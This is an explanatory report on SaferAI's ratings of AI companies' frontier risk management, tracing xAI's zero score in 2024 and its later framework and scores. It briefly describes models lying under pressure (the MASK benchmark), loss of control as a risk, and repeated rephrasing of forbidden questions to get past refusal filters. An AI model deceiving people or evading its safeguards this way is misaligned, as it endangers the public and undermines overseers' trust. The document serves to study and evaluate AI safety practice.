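# SaferAI's October 2024 risk management ratings and xAI's score of zero

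## What did SaferAI rate in October 2024, and how?

On 2 October 2024 the French nonprofit SaferAI published its first ratings of how AI companies manage the risks of their most capable models. It graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI, which came last with 0 out of 5.

SaferAI works on AI risk management and the rules and technical standards that govern it. Its founder, Siméon Campos, directed the development of the ratings and is a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies, according to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI's managing director, Henry Papadatos, led the work on the rating system, according to his OECD profile, *Henry Papadatos*.

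Campos justified the ratings by saying that no government was assessing the companies. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, quoted him in TIME as saying that the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just vetoed a state bill to regulate the industry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings and wrote of the companies, "We can't let them grade their own homework." SaferAI is funded mostly by the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It cannot force companies to act, but it hoped that policymakers, investors and businesses that deploy AI models would use the ratings, and that this would pressure the companies to improve.

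### Safety frameworks and the Seoul pledge

Outsiders who want to know how an AI company handles severe risks usually start with its safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit those risks from its most capable models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies that should keep the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, at an acceptable level. The frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes, such as a biological weapon attack or a loss of human control over an AI system. The developer explains in its framework how it analyses the ways a system could lead to such an outcome, how it gathers evidence about what the system can do, and what safety measures it would consider adequate.

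Few companies had a frontier AI safety policy in 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, covers three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Meta and xAI still had none in December 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

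On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, four months after SaferAI's first ratings came out. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all six companies that SaferAI later rated as signatories. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, as saying that the major AI companies now agreed on "basic safety standards".

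According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge, a company's framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds and the steps the company will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also affirmed that they would follow current good practice, including internal and external red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers and weaknesses.

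The Seoul commitments let a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to check whether a model has crossed them. A company could therefore keep its commitments without putting a number on the risk it accepts. This matters for SaferAI's ratings because SaferAI wanted companies to state that number.

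### The three dimensions of the method

SaferAI developed its method by comparing the three existing safety frameworks with the risk management literature, which other industries have refined over decades. None of the frameworks referred explicitly to that literature. SaferAI's main complaints were that the companies had not defined a risk tolerance, estimated risk in even roughly quantitative terms, or searched for risks systematically. SaferAI drew up a risk management scheme to fill these gaps and then turned it into a rating scale. A few months after the ratings, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presented a longer version of the scheme and defined many of its terms more exactly.

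The first of the three dimensions in the October 2024 method was risk identification. A developer should start with the risks that researchers have already described. In the 2025 version, the developer may leave out one of these risks only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must document the decision.

SaferAI also asked for open-ended red teaming, which means testing a model for dangers without limiting the search to a list of known ones, since such a list will miss new dangers. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long texts. A developer might have judged the risk of biological weapons by what a model learnt in training. Once users can give the model a large body of technical material, it can help with knowledge it didn't learn in training, and the earlier assessment no longer holds. Campos and colleagues also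 want third parties to do some of this testing, with enough time and access to the model, and companies to promise not to suppress the findings.

The developer then turns the dangers it has found into risk models, which set out step by step how an AI model could lead to real harm, so that experts can estimate likelihood and severity. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long done this using event trees, which run forward from a first fault to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. For an AI model, the scenario would include the attacker, the steps the attacker must complete, and the help the model gives at each step. For example, a language model might help a criminal gang find security holes in a piece of software.

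SaferAI considered its second dimension, risk tolerance and analysis, the most important. It has four parts:

- **Risk tolerance:** the level of risk a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm.
- **Capability threshold:** a level of dangerous ability in a model that, once reached, requires stronger safeguards.
- **Mitigation objective:** how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches the capability threshold.
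- **Evaluation protocol:** the procedure for measuring a model's abilities, so that it cannot cross a capability threshold without the company noticing.

Each capability threshold is paired with a mitigation objective. In SaferAI's example, a model that reaches AI safety level 3 (ASL-3) would need protection at "security level 4". The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities are. A company must also use its risk models to show that safeguards of that strength keep a model of that ability within the risk tolerance.

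Risk mitigation, the third dimension, covers the concrete measures a company will take to meet its mitigation objectives. Deployment measures limit the harm people can do with a released model. Containment measures control access to the model itself, for instance by protecting it from theft. SaferAI added a more speculative item, assurance properties, for when tests of a model's abilities can no longer show that it is safe. These are features of the model that would, on their own, give sufficient assurance that the risk is absent. For all of these measures, SaferAI wanted evidence that they would be enough to meet the objective, rather than just a list of safeguards.

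### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues give an example of how the method links a tolerated risk to a particular safeguard. In their example, the risk tolerance is a chance of at most 10% a year that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They express the probability as a number but the severity as a description of an event. In the long run, they would like severity to be a number too, such as the monetary value of economic damage per year.

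Only the 10% comes from SaferAI; the other figures here are placeholders to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a company's risk model has two steps. First, a criminal group gets the model's help in spite of the safeguards. Second, the group uses that help to damage a power grid. Experts judge that, with a model able to pass a certain set of hacking tests, the second step would succeed with a probability of 40% within a year. The company needs

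(chance that the group gets help) × 40% ≤ 10%,

so the chance that the group gets help must be 25% a year or less. That gives the pair. The capability threshold is passing the hacking tests, and the mitigation objective is safeguards good enough to hold the chance of criminal access to 25%.

If a later model is more capable and the 40% becomes 80%, the safeguards must hold the chance of access to 12.5%. If the company tolerates a risk of only 1%, the first model needs safeguards that hold that chance to 2.5%. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so a company can also work out how capable its model may be. If the best available safeguards still leave a 50% chance of access, the company can stay within its 10% limit only with a model weak enough to keep the second step at 20%. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because developers have few safeguards against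 the worst risks and can mainly vary how capable their models are. If a company cannot meet the mitigation objective, it must pause development until it can.

A real calculation would be more complicated, because the 10% has to cover every route to damaged infrastructure and this example has only one. The 40% is the hardest figure to estimate. The 2025 paper suggests surveying experts and grounding their answers in measurements of real models. For example, the experts might decide which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would indicate how much a model raises specific real-world risks.

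The 10% figure is an example of how to state a risk tolerance, and it would be startlingly high in an established industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the number for AI too, and that companies should at least publish their own until they do.

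### The tolerance that nobody states

In 2024, no AI company gave a figure for the risk it would accept. Anthropic wrote in a report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus that its policy aims to bring risks to society "below acceptable levels", but it gave no figure for those levels. SaferAI replied that a company cannot avoid choosing a risk tolerance by declining to state one. A company that decides certain safeguards are enough for a certain level of ability has accepted the risk that remains.

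SaferAI's staff illustrated this with a kind of conversation they had often run into. One person thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because, with that level's safeguards, a scenario that kills more than a million people could well happen. The other puts the chance at about 5%. The first asks whether 5% is acceptable, and the second thinks it is, since nobody can get it much lower and holding back is at least as risky. They are now arguing about how much risk is worth taking, which no test of the model can settle. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 50,000, and someone reading the capability threshold would not learn that anyone had accepted it.

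This seems right about the risk, which exists whether or not anyone has estimated it. It is less convincing about what companies have decided, because a company that never estimated the risk has no figure to hide. SaferAI suspected that some developers made estimates privately and withheld them because numbers might look unserious, but it gave no evidence for that. Its practical complaint does not depend on this suspicion, since critics cannot dispute a company's reasons for a threshold if the company does not give any.

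The risk estimates might be inaccurate. SaferAI conceded that connecting a model's abilities to real-world risk is hard and that little public research existed on how to do it. It had started a project to develop a method, beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks. It also pointed to nuclear power, where the first probabilistic estimates were poor but led experts to publish their methods and submit to outside criticism, and the estimates improved. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can count how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable records for criminals using a new AI model. Even so, a rough public estimate would be more useful to a regulator than an unexplained threshold. SaferAI also argued that a government could more easily impose a risk tolerance than keep rewriting capability thresholds and safeguards as the technology changes.

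### The scale and its limits

SaferAI graded companies on scales from 0 to 5, where 0 means that risk management practices do not exist and 5 means that they are strong. A company needed more than 4 to be labelled "strong". Chow reported the labels "very weak", "weak" and "moderate", with "moderate" going to Anthropic, which had the highest score at 2.2. SaferAI measured companies against good practice in mature industries, so a company could lead its rivals and still get less than half marks. All six companies fell furthest short on risk tolerance, which no AI company had yet supplied.

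SaferAI's summary of the method gives no weights for the three dimensions, so readers can't work out from it how much the lack of a risk tolerance lowered a company's total score. The full methodology is a separate document.

The method also left out internal governance, meaning who in a company is responsible for a risk and who can overrule a decision to release a model, because SaferAI feared double counting. A company with a capable audit team should find more risks and choose better safeguards, and it would already earn points for both. That reasoning is fair, but governance also affects whether a company will stick to its own rules when a competitor is about to release a better model, and well-written thresholds are little evidence that it will. The Seoul commitments did ask companies for internal accountability. SaferAI saw the omission as something to fix, and its later method, with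 65 weighted criteria, has a dimension for governance, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe.

SaferAI did not test any models, so how the models behaved could not affect its October 2024 ratings. TIME got this wrong at first, but corrected its story the same day to say that the researchers had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures and had done no red teaming of their own. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute published its own index, and counted SaferAI's ratings among the most comprehensive related projects. The Institute also considered model behavior in its grades, by giving its expert panel the results of safety benchmarks alongside company policies.

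## How did the six companies compare, and why did xAI get zero?

In October 2024, the three companies that had published a safety framework all scored better than the three that had not. The table shows the results Chow reported and each company's position on frameworks at the time.

| Company | Published framework? | Score out of 5 | SaferAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.2 | Moderate |
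| OpenAI | Yes | Not reported | Weak |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Not reported | Weak |
| Meta | No | Not reported | Very weak |
| Mistral AI | No | Not reported | Very weak |
| xAI | No | 0 | Very weak |

Chow gave exact scores only for the top and bottom companies. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta. DeepMind ranked below Anthropic, so Meta can't have scored much above 1.1.

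Anthropic's score of 2.2 is for an older version of its framework. The company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, two weeks after the ratings came out, and SaferAI did not count the revision. The new version would probably not have closed the largest gap, the lack of a stated risk tolerance. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic still promised to keep risks below an acceptable level and described its capability thresholds in words. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. This is fairly clear, but it doesn't specify what probability of an attack Anthropic would tolerate.

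### Why xAI scored below Meta and Mistral

Campos said xAI got zero because it had barely published anything about risk management, which is a broader complaint than lacking a framework. The lack of a framework can't explain the score, because Meta and Mistral had none either, and Chow singled out only xAI as receiving the lowest possible score. SaferAI also rated red teaming and risk modelling, and a company can publish that kind of work in a technical paper without having a framework.

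In the months before the rating, Meta had tested whether its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered for its own index. Meta had also run uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In one trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts, attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a second with the model's help. In another, pairs of people with low or moderate skills had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack. Meta randomly assigned the pairs to work with or without the model, and specialists judged the plans.

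Meta's descriptions of the trials don't mention removing Llama 3.1's safeguards first. This is a serious weakness, because anyone can download the model and strip them out. Even so, an outsider could read what Meta had done and criticise it. The Institute found no published tests of this kind for xAI's Grok 2 and no uplift trials.

Meta had also written a safety policy in the autumn of 2023, when the British government asked it and six other companies to describe their policies in nine areas of AI safety. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gave Meta's policy 48%. Meta did well on research into the risks of AI but lost points on protecting its models from theft and on preventing misuse. The government didn't ask xAI, so xAI didn't have the same prompt to write a policy.

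Chow did not report Mistral's score or what SaferAI gave it credit for, so it is less clear what set the company apart. Mistral may have been only slightly ahead of xAI.

xAI had not been completely silent about safety. When it announced its chatbot Grok, it listed research directions that interested it, including making models harder to manipulate and using formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Musk had also said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humans are interesting. Neither statement explains how xAI would find out that a model was dangerous, or what it would do next, so it's easy to see why SaferAI gave no points for them.

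Campos hoped the zero would be temporary. He told Chow that xAI might publish something in the next six months, and that SaferAI could then update the grade. He also thought the company should turn its attention to risk now that Grok 2 was competing with ChatGPT. Chow's article includes no comment from xAI, which does not appear to have responded publicly to the rating.

### Published documents and actual practice

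SaferAI's lowest score is meant for companies with no risk management practices, but Campos's only reason for giving it to xAI was that the company had published almost nothing. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing could get the same zero as one that did no testing. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind later made a similar complaint about SaferAI's second rating, objecting that it didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account.

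xAI's zero doesn't show that the company had no risk management practices, but SaferAI had good reason to give it no credit. Outsiders can't check work that a company keeps to itself, and if SaferAI accepted private assurances, its ratings would depend on the companies' honesty. A company that thinks its score is unfair can usually fix it by publishing that work.

xAI's answers to a survey from the Future of Life Institute provide some evidence about what the rating missed. The Institute sent 85 questions to six developers while collecting evidence between May and November 2024. Only xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI really engaged with them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, seems to have filled in at least part of the company's survey, since one answer begins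 "I, Dan".

Some of the answers describe work that might have earned xAI points if it had published it:

- xAI was writing a safety framework, which would state the risk tolerance that its rivals' frameworks lacked.
- It had set two capability thresholds. One was the ability of an expert virologist, and the other was the ability to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Past either threshold, xAI would not let people freely download the model, would restrict customers from training it further, and would check who its customers were.
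- It named two outside companies, Surge and Scale, when asked who had helped to test its best model for dangerous abilities.

The rest of the survey gives little reason to think that xAI was hiding a serious programme. xAI had no safety team yet, although interviews were starting. It did no comprehensive risk assessment before training a model. It had not consulted leading experts on whether its models increased the risk from biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It did not monitor the use of its models to find and ban people who used them for harm. In February 2024, nobody at xAI worked full-time on the security of its AI systems.

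Oversight inside the company was informal. When the Institute asked whether xAI had a body that reviewed decisions to release powerful models, the answer was "Not E's style", apparently a reference to Musk. Hendrycks, an adviser, wrote in response to a question about an internal audit team that he would "look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening". He may well notice problems that way, but he gave no indication that he could stop a release.

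xAI had an excuse for one of the gaps. The Institute asked whether it checked models during training for early signs of abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and xAI replied that the question didn't apply because its models were "not frontier". This is hard to accept. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models and vote for the better one, Grok 2 scored 1248 in November 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had tested for dangerous abilities, scored 1252. OpenAI's o1-preview led the Institute's comparison with 1300. xAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which would make little sense for a company that thought it would stay behind the frontier.

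Nobody outside xAI checked these answers, though a company has little reason to invent unflattering ones. If they are accurate, a rating of everything xAI was doing would probably have been above zero but still low. The thresholds were a real start, but xAI had no safety team to measure whether a model had reached them. SaferAI also wanted evidence that the resulting safeguards would be strong enough.

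### The grades from the December 2024 index

The survey was one source for the AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute published on 11 December 2024. Seven outside experts graded six companies in six areas. The companies included xAI and Meta, but not Mistral, so readers can use the index to check SaferAI's view of the first two. The scores are averages on the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

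| Area | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 (F) | 1.50 (D+) |
| Current harms | 1.00 (D) | 1.18 (D) |
| Safety frameworks | 0.35 (F) | 0.35 (F) |
| Existential safety strategy | 0.35 (F) | 0.17 (F) |
| Governance and accountability | 0.57 (F) | 0.80 (D-) |
| Transparency and communication | 2.23 (C) | 0 (F) |
| Overall | 0.75 (D-) | 0.65 (F) |

The first and third rows fit Campos's explanation closely. The panel gave the two companies the same score for safety frameworks, as expected, since neither had published one. Their scores differed on risk assessment. xAI's average of 0 means that every expert who graded it gave it an F, which the Institute's grading guide defines as not having seriously engaged in risk assessment. Meta's D+ is also a low grade, but the panel credited the company for testing its models before release.

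Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher who served on the panel, told TIME that some developers were "not even doing the basics" and that xAI, Meta and Zhipu AI could improve their risk assessments by adopting existing guidelines.

xAI still finished above Meta overall, because of its score for transparency and communication. That score was the highest of any company, and Meta's was the lowest. Musk had supported SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and had warned about extreme risks from AI for years. Meta had lobbied against the bill, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had called fears of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". xAI also avoided a penalty that the Institute imposed on companies that didn't engage with its survey. Without this area, xAI would average 0.45 and Meta 0.80.

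The two rankings therefore don't conflict. SaferAI gave no points for supporting regulation or warning the public, because neither shows how a company handles the risks of its own models. The Institute's index is a better guide to whether xAI would help or hinder new safety laws. Both projects put xAI at the bottom on risk management.

Their agreement is weaker evidence because they did not work entirely separately. The Institute's evidence sheet lists Chow's article about SaferAI among its sources on dangerous-capability tests, beside a note that no risk assessment information was available for xAI. Bengio, who had endorsed SaferAI's ratings, was also on the panel. But the panel members had xAI's survey answers, which SaferAI's rating did not draw on, and they still gave the company a zero for risk assessment.

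### The deadline, xAI's age and SaferAI's funders

xAI had not broken its Seoul pledge when SaferAI rated it, since the deadline was not until February 2025. But SaferAI was rating what the companies had in place in October 2024, and Grok 2 was already available to the public. Whatever risks it posed did not wait for the deadline. Campos's six months ran until early April 2025, which gave xAI time to meet the deadline and have SaferAI look again.

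The Future of Life Institute also had to decide how to grade an unpublished framework. Its grading guide allowed a D, worth 1 point, if a company was still developing one. xAI had told the Institute that it was doing so, but the panel's grades averaged only 0.35, evidently because most of the graders didn't want to give much credit for a document they couldn't read.

xAI's age is a better excuse. Musk launched the company in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all had longer to hire safety staff and develop procedures. A zero after a year or so is less damning than a zero after ten. However, Mistral also dates from 2023 and still ranked above xAI, though perhaps not by much. More importantly, xAI had been quick to build a model nearly as good as Meta's, and the danger from a model depends on what it can do rather than on how old its developer is. The Institute considered adding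 a third of a point for companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It decided against this for simplicity, and found that the extra points would not have changed the ranking.

SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because Jaan Tallinn, one of its two main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic, the company that came first. Chow named Tallinn as a funder but did not mention the investment. According to a grant page on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, SaferAI's other backers are institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field, and SaferAI can't publish a detailed list of them. Readers therefore can't check whether any other funder has a stake in a company that SaferAI rates.

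No evidence has emerged that Tallinn's money influenced the scores, and SaferAI criticised Anthropic by name for not saying how much risk it would accept. The conflict of interest matters more for Anthropic's 2.2 than for xAI's zero, because judging how good a framework is leaves plenty of room for bias, and a small bias could help a favoured company. xAI's score rested mainly on the claim that it had published almost nothing about risk management, which xAI could have rebutted by pointing to a document.

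## What happened to xAI's rating once it published a framework?

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The draft covered only future models, so it did not apply to the versions of Grok that people were already using. xAI was due to publish a revision by 10 May. It missed that date and finished the revision on 20 August, more than three months late.

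SaferAI published its second ratings on 17 July 2025 and gave xAI 18%, with only xAI's draft framework to grade. Anthropic came first again with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22% and Google DeepMind with 20%, according to TIME. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Campos had hoped that xAI would publish something within six months of the first ratings. He told Semafor that writing their plans down had been "a big step" for many of the companies, but that many plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

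### Why 18% is not a higher mark on the old scale

SaferAI had changed its method since October 2024. It now scored each framework against 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and, for the first time, risk governance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for an adequate account with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. SaferAI weights the criteria by importance and averages them, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

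TIME reported that xAI rose from 0% to 18%, converting the old scores out of 5 to percentages. By the same conversion, Anthropic's 2.2 becomes 44%, and the 14% that TIME gave as Meta's earlier score is 0.7 out of 5. But the old and new scores are not directly comparable, because SaferAI graded different material. In October 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards (documents released with a model that describe its abilities and the tests its developer ran). In July 2025 it considered only the safety framework.

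Meta's 0.7 came from those other publications, so under the new rules Meta would have scored no better than xAI in October 2024.

Anthropic's drop from 44% to 35% is also hard to interpret. Campos blamed it partly on Anthropic's removal of a commitment on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models. SaferAI also told TIME that its more detailed method explained some of the changes in scores. The new method may have affected xAI's eighteen-point rise too, so the rise doesn't measure how much xAI's risk management improved. It does show that xAI, which had published almost nothing before, had now published a document that earned some credit.

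### The highest score for risk tolerance

SaferAI considered risk tolerance the most important gap in 2024, and xAI's draft did better on risk tolerance than any of its main rivals' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reproduced SaferAI's detailed scores in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, as Stelling and colleagues confirm.

| Company | Total | Setting a risk tolerance | Risk identification |
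|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 7% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 27% |
| Meta | 22% | 24% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3% | 17% |
| xAI | 18% | 57% | 5% |

xAI's 57% comes from three criteria about how clearly a company defines its tolerance. The company got 90% for defining it at least in words, 75% for attaching probabilities to described scenarios, and 50% for expressing both probability and severity as numbers. The sheet weights each of these at 33%, which gives

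(90% + 75% + 50%) × 0.33 ≈ 71%.

That result counts for 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other 20% is for how the company chose its tolerance, including whether it consulted the public or regulators and whether it justified departures from the norms of other industries. xAI got nothing there, so its score was

71% × 0.8 + 0% × 0.2 ≈ 57%.

Setting a tolerance makes up only 35% of the risk analysis dimension. The other 65% is for turning the tolerance into capability thresholds and mitigation objectives, where xAI scored 18%, the lowest of the five companies. It got 10% for using risk models to show that its safeguards would keep risk below the tolerance, and 10% for a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. Overall, xAI scored 31% on the dimension, the same as Google DeepMind and lower than Meta and OpenAI.

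The sheet appears to contain an error that lowered xAI's total by about one percentage point. xAI scored 50% for describing its risk thresholds in words, 75% for putting numbers on them and 0% for tracking outside changes in risk. With the stated weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, those scores average 56%, but the sheet lists 33%.

xAI's weakest known result was its 5% for risk identification. Nearly all of that came from a 25% for covering risks that researchers had already described. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the sheet, xAI got nothing for open-ended red teaming, though Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind got nothing for it either. The larger difference was in risk modelling, where xAI scored 1% and Meta 69%.

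xAI had put numbers on the risk it would accept but had hardly begun to explain how its models might cause harm. An outsider therefore could not tell whether xAI was keeping to those numbers, which greatly reduces the value of the 57%. These two dimensions make up half of the total, so xAI must have averaged about 18% on the other two, treatment and governance.

### What the July rating left out

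Google DeepMind complained that SaferAI had overlooked some of its safety work. Campos acknowledged to TIME that the company did some good safety research, but said its policies contained few solid commitments.

Stelling and colleagues accept that some companies would score higher if SaferAI counted research papers and model cards. They excluded these documents because large companies publish more, and because a paper describes what a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to continuing. They also concede that the ratings miss what companies do in private, but see little reason for companies to keep plans secret unless they are sensitive.

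The choice is reasonable for comparing commitments, but it lets a company earn marks for promises it doesn't keep. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a safety report in the same month as the rating. Nolan (2025) described the release in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published in Fortune on the day the ratings came out. Stelling and colleagues use the release as an example of a company not following its own framework. They worry that ratings like theirs could encourage "safetywashing", in which a company writes good policies to look safer than it is.

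### The August 2025 framework

xAI's finished framework applied to the models the company was already offering. It covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and set a numerical limit for each (xAI, 2025).

For malicious use, xAI focused on requests that could foreseeably contribute to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon for which its models should refuse detailed help: planning, getting around supply controls, acquiring materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out the laboratory methods. It chose these steps with several outside organisations, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and block the answers. xAI would deploy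 a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test.

This is much more concrete than anything xAI had described in 2024, but the 1 in 20 is a limit on how often a safeguard fails, not a risk tolerance. If a user rephrases a forbidden question 20 times and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts would not be independent, and one answer would be far from enough to build a weapon. Estimating the probability of an attack from xAI's limit would require a risk model that connects the two. xAI quantified the severity of the events it was worried about but described their probability only as "non-trivial".

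xAI had weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, so it relied on training and instructing them to refuse clearly criminal requests. It had not yet identified steps to block, as it had for biological and chemical weapons.

The limit for loss of control was looser. xAI would deploy a system that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Honesty is relevant to whether people can control a model, but MASK does not test whether the model would resist correction or shutdown.

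xAI also left itself room to ignore its own limits. It wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. If a running system made a catastrophe materially and "unjustifiably" more likely, xAI "may" temporarily shut it down. A company may need some discretion in an emergency, but wording this loose makes it difficult to establish afterwards that xAI broke a commitment.

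### A better account of the risks, but a lower score

xAI scored 17% in SaferAI's December 2025 study, ranking eighth among the twelve companies that had published frameworks by that October. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 35% for Anthropic, with a median of 18.5%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

| xAI's scores | July 2025 | December 2025 |
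|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 5% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31% | 21% |
| Risk treatment and governance, averaged | about 18% | 12% |
| Total | 18% | 17% |

xAI's overall score barely changed, but its component scores changed a great deal. Its score for risk modelling rose from 1% to 31%, second only to Meta's 41%. The increase fits the August framework's detailed account of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon, and the outside help xAI had in writing it.

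Over the same period, xAI's score for setting a risk tolerance fell from 57% to 13%. It scored 50% for defining the tolerance in words and 0% on both criteria that require numbers. In one passage, Stelling and colleagues instead give xAI 33% and say it had the most quantitative approach to risk tolerance. That figure may be left over from an earlier round of scoring, since their table has no company above 22% and xAI's 13% follows from the scores listed beneath it.

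A change in SaferAI's criteria could explain some of the fall. In July, SaferAI asked whether a company had defined its tolerance for "most" risks, and in December it asked about all of them. xAI's August framework has numerical limits for biology, chemistry and dishonesty but none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, so the stricter wording would lower xAI's score.

OpenAI's scores help distinguish between the two explanations because SaferAI graded the same April 2025 framework both times. OpenAI's score for turning a tolerance into thresholds and safeguards fell from 44% to 29%, so SaferAI had become stricter in at least part of the assessment. But OpenAI's score for setting a tolerance stayed at 16%. The comparison is an imperfect test because OpenAI had few points to lose on the numerical criteria.

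More likely, xAI's document had changed. Its score for putting numbers on its risk thresholds also fell, from 75% to 10%, while OpenAI's stayed at 25%. xAI had apparently dropped or weakened figures from the draft that SaferAI valued, and SaferAI did not regard the new limits on answers and dishonesty as a substitute.

xAI's lowest score was for risk treatment, where its 5% was the worst of all twelve companies. It got no credit for measures that control access to its models. In the August framework xAI had said only that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state, without describing the measures or offering evidence.

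xAI scored 19% for governance, but its marks within that category varied widely. SaferAI gave it 75% for assigning responsibility for particular risks and 75% for encouraging employees to speak up, since xAI promised them anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in the framework. xAI got only 10% for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and 0% for oversight by a board or any other body.

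### The 2026 framework and the latest index

The company has since changed its name. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls it "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", though the company's latest framework uses the name xAI LLC.

That framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). The list comes from the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin of safety. It says it will estimate the probability and severity of harm. It names the security standards it follows and promises to report serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

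xAI's view of cyberattacks has changed too. In August 2025 it had treated its models' limited hacking ability as a reason to rely on basic refusals. It now writes that the most advanced models can already give attackers meaningful help, and adds filters and monitoring to the refusals.

The new framework covers more of the process SaferAI wants, but it has no numerical risk limits. It drops the 1 in 20 limit, the MASK limit, and the figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion. xAI refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving their values, so outsiders can check whether it has carried out an assessment but not whether a model passed. The new framework also drops the promise of anonymous reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns.

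SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence in that index, but its own panel of seven experts assigned the grades.

The panel gave xAI an F, with a score of 0.65 out of 4.3. In both 2025 editions it had received a D, with 1.23 in the summer and 1.17 in the winter. It fell from fourth place to seventh of nine, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that had no safety framework.

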